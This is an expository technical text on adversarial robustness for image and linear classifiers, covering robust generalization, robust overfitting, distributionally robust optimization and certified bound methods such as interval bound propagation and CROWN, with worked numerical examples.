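If an algorithm solved the training problem exactly, with the inner attack always finding the worst allowed change and the outer step finding the best weights, the guarantee would cover only the training set. A model can be robust on that finite sample without being robust on new inputs. Even a low robust loss over the whole data distribution D is an average, so some inputs could still be easy to attack.

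### How many examples robustness needs

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows how large the gap between training and test accuracy under attack can be. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 45.8% of the test images. It was 87.3% accurate on unmodified test images, so its failure to generalize was mostly a failure of robustness.

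One explanation is that robustness needs more data than accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input with d coordinates is yθ plus random noise, where θ is a fixed vector of length √d. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). One labeled example x is then enough for ordinary accuracy, because the linear classifier with weights yx has an error rate of at most 1% with high probability.

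If an attacker can shift every coordinate by ε, averaging yx over roughly ε²√d examples brings the robust error down to 1%. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm, using any type of model, can get the robust error much below 50%, the error from always giving the same label.

The extra examples are needed to average out noise in the learned weights, as a calculation with a million coordinates shows. Suppose each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 15. After one example, the score of a new input averages 1,000,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 225,000, so errors are very rare. But each weight is mostly noise, and the absolute weights sum to about 12 million. With ε = 0.25, an attacker can therefore shift the score by about 3 million and succeeds almost every time. When the weights are averaged over 10 examples, the attack still succeeds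 on about a third of inputs, and with 15 it succeeds on fewer than 0.1%.

How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found only a small gap between robustness in training and in testing, and they suggest this is because its pixels are nearly all black or white. In their second model of data, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 needs no more data for robustness than for accuracy. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues uses thresholds in a similar way, so its success is weak evidence that adversarial training will work as well on photographs.

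Some of the additional data can be unlabeled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability, meaning whether the prediction stays the same under attack, which can be measured without labels. *Robust Alignment* (2026) proves that in the Gaussian model, about √d unlabeled points can close the gap. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for similar models that additional examples can at first widen the difference in test error between adversarially trained and standard models.

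### Robust overfitting

Longer training can also make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the test error under PGD throughout training. This error fell to 43.2% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the schedule first cut the step size for the weights. After that, the loss under attack kept falling on the training images, but the test error under attack rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

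They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers):

| Dataset and attack limit | Lowest test error under PGD | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

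In this case, PGD keeps working on the training images, but the resulting robustness does not carry over to new inputs. This differs from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, where the inner attack stops working.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the weights from the point in training when the error under attack on those images was lowest. With a smaller network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, close to the network's best possible result of 46.7%. When training ran to the end, penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 additional images, labeled by a standard classifier, the lowest error was 40.2%. These results suggest that a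 defender should often use weights other than those that best solve the training problem.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that lose their robustness late in training. The network still classifies the unmodified images correctly, but the margin around them shrinks, probably because the network has memorized noise in the training images, which distorts the boundary in ways an attacker can exploit. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves, in a theoretical model, that training ends in this state, with good accuracy on clean data but poor robustness on new data.

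Noisy labels can make a gap unavoidable. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider models that predict a number, with squared error as the loss. If the labels have a random component with variance s², no model can have an expected error below s² on new data, with or without an attacker. On the training data it can, by memorizing the noise. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance and the attacker can move an input by ρ, then

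robust test error − robust training error ≥ s² − (√(training error) + Lρ)²

With s² = 0.25, a clean training error of 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. The inequality also holds for ρ = 0, so noisy labels would cause a gap even without an attacker.

A model can fit its training data perfectly and still be robust on new inputs. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) study a simplified two-layer version of the transformer, a network that weighs the parts of an image against each other. One patch of each image carries the class signal and the others contain noise. If the signal is strong enough and the allowed change is small relative to the signal, adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero, and the robust test error is also small. The proof assumes an exact inner attack and noise-free labels,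 which removes the cause of the gap in the previous example.

### When another learner would succeed

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that minimizing the robust training error can be the wrong method altogether. An example uses 300 points, all labeled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The family of classifiers has one member for every choice of 100 of these points. Each classifier outputs −1 at one isolated spot near each of its 100 points and +1 everywhere else, and no two classifiers output −1 at the same spot.

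Now suppose the data come from only 200 of the points. One classifier in the family has all its faults near the other 100, so its robust error is zero. A learner who draws 100 examples can easily find a classifier that is robust on all of them. But the examples don't show which of the unseen points can occur in the data, so the chosen classifier has a robust error of about 27% on average. A classifier that always answers +1 would have zero robust error, but it does not belong to the family.

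More examples would solve this case, but Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many such families into one for which no fixed number of examples is enough if the learner must return a member of the family. The combined family has the lowest nontrivial VC dimension, the usual measure of complexity, and ordinary learning from it is easy. They proved that for every family with a finite VC dimension, some learner succeeds if it may return a classifier from outside the family, although it sometimes needs exponentially many examples. They built the combined family to make training fail, so the impossibility result does not show that neural networks behave this way. It does rule out a general proof that low robust training error carries over to new inputs whenever ordinary training error does.

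### When adversarial training makes robustness worse

With few examples, adversarial training can even produce a less robust model than ordinary training. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proves this for linear classifiers trained until they separate the training examples with the widest possible margin. Suppose inputs have 1,000 coordinates, where the first is 6 times the label and the rest are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift the first coordinate by up to 4.5, which never changes its sign, so a classifier that used only this coordinate would never fail.

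With just 50 training examples, the noise also separates the two classes by chance, and the trained classifier uses both the signal and the noise. The attack in adversarial training shrinks the signal from 6 to 1.5 in every example, so the classifier gives the signal only a quarter as much weight, relative to the noise, as it would after ordinary training. The paper's formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after adversarial training.

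Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of birds when an attacker could darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training increased the error under attack with fewer than about 200 training images and reduced it with more. They found a similar effect when the attacker placed small black masks on CIFAR-10 images, and a more exact inner attack during training made the results worse. These are all "directed" attacks, which remove information about the class. Adversarial training normally makes networks far more robust against the usual small pixel changes.

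### Limit theorems for the training objective

A central limit theorem gives the distribution of random error in large samples. Kim and Kwon (2026) prove two such theorems for adversarial training in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*. Let Rₙ be the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach on n training examples. Under their conditions, √n times the difference between Rₙ and its expected value approaches a normal distribution. Collecting 100 times as many examples therefore reduces the random variation in Rₙ about tenfold.

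This describes how much Rₙ varies from one training set to another, not how far it is, on average, from the lowest risk on the whole distribution. Their other theorem compares these two values, but only after adding random noise to the inputs. For a classifier that is optimal on the training set, they also bound the expected extra risk on new data. When inputs have d ≥ 3 coordinates, this bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), so for CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, halving it would take 2^3072 times as many examples. If the data effectively fill only 20 dimensions, it would take about a million times as many. These are upper bounds, so actual learning may be much faster.

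The theorems do not cover the standard perturbation set, which puts a hard limit ε on how far the attacker can move an input. Kim and Kwon replace that limit with a cost that grows smoothly with distance. They illustrate the problem with the hard limit using three equally common classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each of which the attacker can move by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1. All three can reach (0, 0), where no classifier can tell them apart, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further left, it can no longer be moved to the same place as either of the others, and the lowest possible risk drops to 1/3. A tiny difference between the sample and the true distribution can therefore change the lowest possible risk sharply. The theorems also let the classifier be any function, so they do not describe what a particular network learns.

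### An average can hide inputs that fail

Even with unlimited data, the objective takes the worst-case loss on each input and then averages over inputs. Imagine two ten-class models tested on 10,000 inputs. Model A has a worst-case cross-entropy loss of 0.05 on every input, which is below ln 2, so no attack can succeed on any of them. Model B has a worst-case loss of 0.01 on 9,900 inputs and 4 on the other 100. Its average is (99 + 400) / 10,000 = 0.0499, slightly lower than A's, so B does better on the minimax objective. But a loss of 4 is above ln 10 (about 2.30), so an attacker can make B misclassify all 100 of those inputs.

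If the 100 inputs are all of one kind, such as pictures taken at night, the model may have no robustness for that kind. Some forms of distributionally robust optimization address this problem directly. A failure rate of 1% also means many failures once a model processes millions of inputs. Empirical robust accuracy has the same weakness as the loss, because it does not show on which inputs the model is least robust or how small a change can fool it on them.

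Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, describe a test that concentrates on weak points. It uses canaries, examples that an auditor plants in the training data to see how the model treats them. For CIFAR-10, the audit has four steps:

1. Train a reference model and find the 1% of training images (500) that seem closest to a decision boundary.
2. Keep these images unchanged, but replace each correct label with the wrong class that the reference model considers most likely.
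3. Train a new model on the altered data with the defense under test.
4. For each canary that the model now assigns to the wrong class, search with PGD for an allowed change that brings back the correct class.

With ordinary PGD training, the model learned the wrong label for 67.40% of the canaries. At ε = 8/255, the search restored the correct class for 91.10% of these, and a limit of 4/255 was enough for 61.13%. A conventional attack on correctly classified test images succeeded 36.82% of the time. Test accuracy under attack was 51.31%, compared with 49.43% for a model trained without canaries, so the usual measurement did not reveal the weak points.

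The two success rates measure different things. An ordinary attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, while the attack on a canary turns a planted error back into the correct answer. The model had to learn each planted label despite thousands of similar images with correct labels, so a small change unsurprisingly undoes it. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the wrong labels at random, the model learned only 3% of the canaries, about 15 images, but the search still restored the correct answer for 80% of those. Most of the difference from 36.82% therefore seems to come from the mislabeling rather than the careful choice of images.

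The audit shows that a model's predictions can be very fragile at particular points while its average robustness looks normal. It cannot measure how many correctly labeled inputs are equally fragile, and 91.10% is not an estimate of the failure rate in use. Jung and Szyller also tested two defenses with certificates. The certificates covered much smaller changes for canaries than for ordinary images, in one case an average ℓ2 radius of 0.061 compared with 0.449. No attack succeeded within a certified radius.

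## Distributionally robust optimization: the worst distribution instead of the worst input

In adversarial training, the attacker has the same limit for every input and treats each input separately. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead lets the attacker choose the whole data distribution from a set that the defender specifies. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place it between two older methods. Stochastic programming assumes that the decision-maker knows the distribution exactly. Robust optimization assumes only a set of possible values and prepares for the worst one, which can be far too cautious. DRO minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution Q in a set U:

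min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

U is called the ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning, U usually contains every distribution within some distance of the observed data.

The right size for U depends on its purpose. If U is meant to avoid overfitting, it can shrink as data accumulate, because a larger sample resembles the true distribution more closely. But its size has to stay fixed when the purpose is to resist an attacker, since more training data does not weaken the attacker.

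### Wasserstein distance

The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose one distribution has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and another has half at 1 and half at 3. We can move the half at 0 to 1 and the half at 1 to 3, for an average distance of 1.5. We can also leave the half at 1 in place and move the half at 0 to 3, which again averages 1.5. No other way of moving the probability has a lower average, so the distance is 1.5.

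The ∞-Wasserstein distance counts only the longest move in a plan. In this example it is 2, because the longest move in the best plan is from 1 to 3. For p between 1 and ∞, the p-Wasserstein distance averages the pth powers of the distances and takes the pth root, so long moves count for more as p grows.

The distance between two labeled images is a norm of the difference between their pixels if their labels match, and infinite otherwise, so the attacker can change an image's pixels but not its label. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data.

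### Adversarial training as a special case

With an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε as the ambiguity set, DRO is the same problem as adversarial training:

max over Q within ε of D of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ] = E_D[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Kuhn and colleagues prove this for a class of losses that includes every continuous one, on a closed and bounded input space such as images with pixel values from 0 to 1. In the first half of the proof, an attacker moves every input to its worst allowed point. No move is longer than ε, so the resulting distribution is in the ball, and its average loss is the robust loss. The second half shows that no distribution in the ball has a higher average loss. All of a distribution's probability comes from inputs at most ε away, so the loss at each new point is at most the maximum for the input it came from. The attacker may split one input's probability among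 several points, but their average loss cannot exceed the highest loss among them.

*Adversarial flows* (2024) proves the equivalence using a distance that rules out changing labels. The equivalence means that if the robust loss is 0.1 at ε = 8/255, the average loss is also at most 0.1 on images from any camera that alters the originals by no more than 8/255 per pixel. But the inner maximization is as hard as before, because the worst distribution consists of the worst version of every input.

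*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses the equivalence to defend against tampering with training data. If someone has moved each training input by at most ε, the original distribution is within ε of the altered one. The robust loss on the altered data is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the original data, and adversarial training minimizes that bound without access to the original data.

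### What an average budget allows

A ball that limits the average distance allows very different attacks. With 100 equally weighted points and an average budget of 0.1, the total budget is 10, and the attacker may spend all of it on one point. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 never considers such a move. For a p-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, the furthest that one of the 100 points can go is 0.1 × 100^(1/p):

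| Ball of radius 0.1 | Longest possible move of one point |
|---|---|
| 1-Wasserstein | 10 |
| 2-Wasserstein | 1 |
| 4-Wasserstein | 0.32 |
| ∞-Wasserstein | 0.1 |

For the same radius, each of these balls contains all the ones below it in the table, as Chu (2026) recalls in *Concave Certificates*. A bound on the worst-case loss under an average budget therefore also holds for adversarial training with a per-input limit of the same size. A bound for adversarial training can fail badly under the average budget.

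Suppose the absolute values of a linear classifier's weights sum to 20, and it classifies every input correctly with a margin of 5. Each input is then 5/20 = 0.25 from the decision boundary in ℓ∞ distance. An attacker who can move each input by at most 0.1 can't cause any errors. An attacker who can move inputs by at most 0.1 on average can move 40% of them by 0.25 and leave the rest alone, which raises the error rate to about 40%.

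The loss can rise even more sharply. Kuhn and colleagues show that for a convex loss on an unbounded input space, the worst average loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball is the ordinary average plus the radius times the loss's steepest slope. For the classifier above, this adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to an average logistic loss of 0.007, whereas the robust loss with a limit of 0.1 per input is only 0.049. Usually no single distribution reaches the maximum. The attacker approaches it by moving an ever smaller share of the data ever further, but real images can't be moved arbitrarily far because their pixel values have limits.

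For squared error, the worst case can be infinite. If the attacker moves a fraction q of the data by 0.1/q, the average squared error rises by roughly q × (0.1/q)² = 0.01/q, which grows without limit as q shrinks. Chu proves for linear regression that the worst case is infinite whenever the loss grows like a higher power of the error than p, the order of the Wasserstein distance. A 2-Wasserstein ball keeps the worst-case squared error finite.

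An average budget can represent an attacker who concentrates on a few valuable targets, but it also allows very large changes, some of which may alter what an image shows. Choosing the ball's distance and radius poses the same problem as choosing a perturbation set.

### A price instead of a budget

Sinha and colleagues used DRO to build a training method with a provable inner step. Their attacker has a budget ρ for the average squared Euclidean distance. They considered the problem intractable for deep networks at an arbitrary ρ, so they replaced the budget with a price γ for each unit of squared distance. The loss on one example becomes

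φγ(θ; x, y) = max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ]

There is no hard limit on how far the attacker can move the input. The attacker stops when moving it further would increase the penalty for distance more than the loss.

The method works because a high enough price leaves the search with only one peak. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is the smoothness constant. The loss may curve upward, but only by a limited amount. The penalty term curves downward everywhere, and if γ is greater than L, it always outweighs the loss. The difference is then strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. It has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent approaches it quickly from any starting point. (For the squared distance, γ > L/2 is already enough. Sinha and colleagues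 state the condition for a more general family of costs.)

A linear classifier with logistic loss shows how this works. Let the weights have a Euclidean length of 2, which makes L = 1, and suppose that every input has a margin of 1. Moving an input by a distance d toward the boundary lowers its margin by 2d, so with γ = 1 the attacker maximizes

log(1 + exp(2d − 1)) − d²

The only maximum is at d = 0.5, where the input reaches the boundary. The loss there is 0.693 and the penalty for the move is 0.25, so φγ is 0.443, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.313.

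A unique maximum also solves the problem with the outer step. Because there are no ties, Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the moved input is the gradient of φγ. Sinha and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent approaches a stationary point of the penalized objective at the usual rate for smooth nonconvex problems. Stopping the inner search slightly short of the maximum adds an error that does not grow with the number of training steps.

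The proof excludes ReLU networks, so Sinha and colleagues used exponential linear units (ELUs), which have a similar shape but no kink. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

### From the penalty to a certificate

The price is also related to the original budget. For any distribution D,

max over Q within budget ρ of E_Q[ L ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of ( γρ + E_D[ φγ ] )

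By the definition of φγ, when an attacker moves an input, the loss at the new point is at most φγ at the original input plus γ times the squared distance moved. The average squared distance cannot exceed ρ, so the average loss is at most E_D[φγ] + γρ. Every γ therefore gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. Blanchet and Murthy proved that the best γ makes this bound exact.

In the example above, the bound with γ = 1 is ρ + 0.443. The table compares it with the exact worst case:

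| Average squared distance ρ | Bound with γ = 1 | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.31 |

The bound is exact at ρ = 0.25, the average squared distance the attacker chooses under this penalty. At other budgets it is looser but still a valid upper bound.

To cover new data, Sinha and colleagues add a term for the randomness of the training sample. With high probability, for all weights, budgets and prices at once,

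worst-case loss on D ≤ γρ + average of φγ on the training data + sampling error

For a model with d weights and n training examples, the sampling error scales as √(d/n). With a million weights and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(d/n) is about 4, before multiplying by constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. By comparison, assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

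They also give a version that has no sampling error but covers only a particular set of test images. A limit of ρ on the average squared length of the changes allows everything that a limit of ρ on each image allows. So γρ plus the average of φγ on those images is also an upper bound on the robust loss on them when each image can change by a squared length of up to ρ. This is a certificate in the sense used throughout only if the computed values of φγ are true maxima.

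### The MNIST experiment

For MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37. A change of length 2 was then worthwhile for the attacker only if it raised the loss by at least 1.5. They compared the resulting network with an ordinary one and with networks trained against one-step, iterated and PGD attacks of comparable size.

All the networks classified at least 99% of unchanged test images correctly. The network trained with the penalty was the most robust under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks. But these attacks used only 15 steps, and a stronger attack could change the comparison.

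The certificate has two gaps in this experiment. First, the penalized loss was strongly concave for only 98% of the training data. For the other 2%, about 1,200 images, gradient ascent may stop below the maximum. This makes φγ too small, so the supposed upper bound may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Second, Sinha and colleagues left the sampling error out of the certificate they plotted. The curve was above the worst-case loss they estimated on test images, but without the sampling error it is not a proved bound for new data.

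They then halved γ to allow larger changes. Strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data, and they wrote that for large budgets their method becomes "a heuristic just like the other approaches". Under large attacks, especially ℓ∞ ones, their method did worse than networks trained against large ℓ∞ changes.

Using an ℓ∞ distance in the penalty does not fix this. The squared ℓ∞ norm depends only on the pixel that changes most, so changing any other pixel slightly adds no penalty and no downward curvature. The guarantee for the inner step therefore does not apply to the ℓ∞ box used in most adversarial training.

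The penalty also helped with changes that no attacker had chosen. Sinha and colleagues trained two programs to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart for up to 400 time steps, one normally and the other with penalized worst-case changes to the state. They then altered the physics. With stronger gravity, the normal program lasted 190 steps on average and the robust program 399. With a heavier pole, the averages were 150 and 334.

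### Reweighting the data

Many forms of DRO change how often inputs occur but never the inputs themselves. They measure the distance between distributions with an f-divergence:

D_f(Q‖D) = E_D[ f(Q/D) ]

Q/D is the ratio of an input's new probability to its old one, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best-known f-divergence. If Q gives any probability to inputs that never occur under D, the divergence is infinite. An f-divergence ball around a training set therefore contains only reweighted versions of the same examples, so no distribution in the ball includes the altered panda unless the training set already does.

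*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds no strong theoretical connection between f-divergence sets and adversarial training. These sets are naturally suited to handling changes in the mix of data, such as more pictures taken at night. The worst weights for the existing examples are also much easier to find than the worst inputs, because the attacker needs only the loss on each example.

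But for classification, DRO may not provide this protection. Suppose the attacker can make any example up to ten times as frequent. Model C is wrong on 1% of images, which are all the images taken at night. Model D is wrong on 2% of images, spread evenly over all conditions. The attacker puts as much weight as possible on the errors, so the worst-case error is 10% for C and 20% for D. DRO therefore selects C, just as ordinary training would, even though C gets every night image wrong.

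Weihua Hu and colleagues proved in 2018 that a classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error over an f-divergence ball. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error rate and never falls as that rate rises. They extended the conclusion to common surrogate losses when the model is flexible enough to represent any classifier. With a less flexible model, reweighting can still change which classifier training finds.

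Group DRO avoids the problem by dividing the data into known groups and minimizing the average loss of the worst group. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, so the attacker can change how common night pictures are but cannot pick out the misclassified images within a group. With error as the loss, group DRO selects model D, which has a worst-group error of 2%, over model C, which has one of 100%. The defender has to know which groups matter and have enough examples of each. A failure that affects only a small part of a group can still have little effect on the group's average loss.

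### Moving and reweighting together

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) studies ambiguity sets that let the attacker both reweight the examples and then move them, with a penalty for each change. In practice, training generates adversarial examples as usual and gives more weight to those with the highest losses. The paper cites earlier experiments in which this reweighting improved robustness.

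Distributionally robust optimization can reverse the ranking of models A and B from the previous section. A's worst-case loss is 0.05 on every input, while B's is 4 on 1% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest, so B has a slightly lower average and ranks first under adversarial training. If the attacker can also make inputs up to ten times as frequent, B's average rises to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.409, while A's stays at 0.05. Hu's result does not rule out this reversal, because the comparison uses losses rather than errors and is between two particular models.

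Birrell and Shen prove how close the best worst-case loss on a sample is to the best on the whole distribution. Let the loss lie between 0 and β. For an attacker who only moves inputs, the probability that the two values differ by at least 2Dₙ + t in a given direction is at most

exp(−2t²n/β²)

With 60,000 examples, β = 10 and t = 0.1, this is about 6 in a million. The other term, Dₙ, measures how varied the losses of the possible models are. It depends on a kind of complexity measure that Sinha and colleagues warned can be prohibitively large for deep networks, so the bound may have little practical use for such networks.

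The bound does not depend on the ball's radius r, unlike earlier results. One earlier bound for p-Wasserstein balls had an error term proportional to 1/r^(p−1), a factor of 100 when p = 2 and r = 0.01. Other earlier bounds did not shrink to zero with more data when the radius stayed fixed. The new theorem also covers the hard limit of standard adversarial training.

A companion result shows that if the trained model's worst-case loss on the sample is within ε of the minimum, its worst-case loss on the whole distribution is also within ε of the minimum, plus a statistical error. Nobody knows how large ε is for a deep network trained with PGD. The theorem bounds the error from training on a sample, but not the difference between the loss under the attack and the robust loss.

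Kim and Kwon, whose limit theorems appeared in the previous section, use a penalty of (distance/ε)^p for moving an input. The penalty for a move of 1.5ε is 2.25 with p = 2 and about 3,300 with p = 20, while the penalty for moves well below ε approaches zero as p grows. A high power therefore approximates a hard limit. For smooth penalties of this kind, they prove that some sequence of optimal classifiers and attacks on growing samples converges to an optimal pair for the true distribution. With a hard limit, the optimal classifiers may fail to converge.

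Chu's 2026 result instead bounds the worst-case loss of a given model on its data, without requiring the loss to be smooth. Let G(t) be the most that the loss on any training example can rise when its input moves by a distance t, and let H be the lowest concave function that is nowhere below G. Because H is concave, the average of its values is at most its value at the average. The average loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius ε can therefore rise by at most H(ε).

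This can be much tighter than a bound based on the steepest slope. For example, the sigmoid activation function has a maximum slope of 1/4, so when its input changes by 10, the slope bound on the change in its output is 2.5, even though the output always stays between 0 and 1. Chu's bound is 0.987. Computing G exactly for a deep network is often intractable, so Chu combines bounds for single layers, which gives a computable but looser bound.

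### Coverage, computation and proof

No form of DRO is best in all three respects. Wider coverage usually makes the worst case harder to compute. Methods whose inner problem is easy to solve either limit the attacker to existing inputs or require smooth networks and small changes.

| Method | What the attacker may do | What the defender can compute | What theorems establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (∞-Wasserstein ball) | Move every input by up to ε | The attack loss, which may be too low | Near-optimality on new data if training nearly solves the problem on the sample |
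| DRO with an average budget | Move a few inputs far or many a little | The exact worst case for some convex losses, otherwise bounds | An upper bound, often a loose one for deep networks |
| Penalized DRO (Sinha and colleagues) | Move inputs at a price γ | The true inner maximum if γ exceeds the smoothness constant | An upper bound for any budget, plus a sampling error for new data |
| f-divergence DRO | Change the frequency of existing examples | The worst weights, from the list of losses | No gain over ordinary training when the loss is the error rate |
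| Group DRO | Change the proportions of known groups | The average loss of each group | A bound for every mixture of the groups, but none for altered inputs |

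## Certified methods: proving a bound on the worst case

Certified methods compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss without searching for the worst input, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound. Researchers call these methods sound because they never certify an unsafe input, although they can fail to certify a safe one if the bound is too high.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which PGD misses a change that causes an error. The network still classified an image of an eight correctly after an attack with 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points, at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a two.

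Certified methods usually work with margins. A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. A prediction is safe if every margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set. A lower bound on the margins therefore gives an upper bound on the loss.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it. For an ℓ∞ box, a pixel with value x starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. IBP then computes the remaining intervals one layer at a time.

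A linear layer computes Wx + b. If the inputs have intervals with centers μ and radii r, the outputs have intervals with

center Wμ + b and radius |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the new ends.

As an example, take a network with two inputs, x = (0.6, 0.4), and two ReLUs:

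h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1), margin = h₁ − 2h₂

The table gives the intervals for two sizes of box:

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Margin | 0.2 to 1.2 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
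| True lowest margin | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.1 the margin cannot fall below 0.2, which proves that the prediction is safe. At ε = 0.15 the prediction is still safe, but the interval includes negative values, so it does not prove this. A margin of −0.1 would require both h₁ = 0.7, which happens only at x₁ = 0.45, and h₂ = 0.4, which happens only at x₁ = 0.75, so no input produces it. IBP still includes −0.1 in the interval because it treats the two units as independent.

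An extreme case is a network with the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, which is always 0.5. For x between −1 and 1, IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1 and the output between −0.5 and 1.5, so it cannot prove that the output is positive.

These errors can grow quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of the tighter bounds inside MNIST networks with intervals, which moved the final bounds by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. IBP's great advantage is that it needs little computation, which Gowal and colleagues compare to running the network twice.

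### Linear relaxations

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. It puts every unit between two linear functions, one that is never above the unit's value and one that is never below it. Linear layers need no approximation. Neither does a ReLU whose input is always positive, since it leaves the input unchanged, or one whose input is always negative, since it outputs zero. That leaves the unstable ReLUs, whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. For these,

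λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the values of the ReLU at l and u. Starting from the output, the verifier replaces each unit with one of its bounds, layer by layer, until only the input remains. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is then easy to find.

In the example with ε = 0.15, the first ReLU is stable, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The second has l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, so h₂ is at most ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). It follows that

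margin ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (4/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.2, at x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 0.25. This bound certifies the prediction, which IBP could not do, and it is exact in this example.

CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, sets λ to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts λ separately for each unstable ReLU to make the final bound as tight as possible. For the network that always outputs 0.5, the lower bound is (λ − ½)x. CROWN's rule sets λ = 0, so the bound's lowest value is −0.5, no better than IBP's. The best choice, λ = ½, raises that value to 0, which is still not positive.

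Linear relaxations need a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096-dimensional inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but running CROWN, a linear relaxation method, on a batch of 2,048 inputs took about 27 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each.

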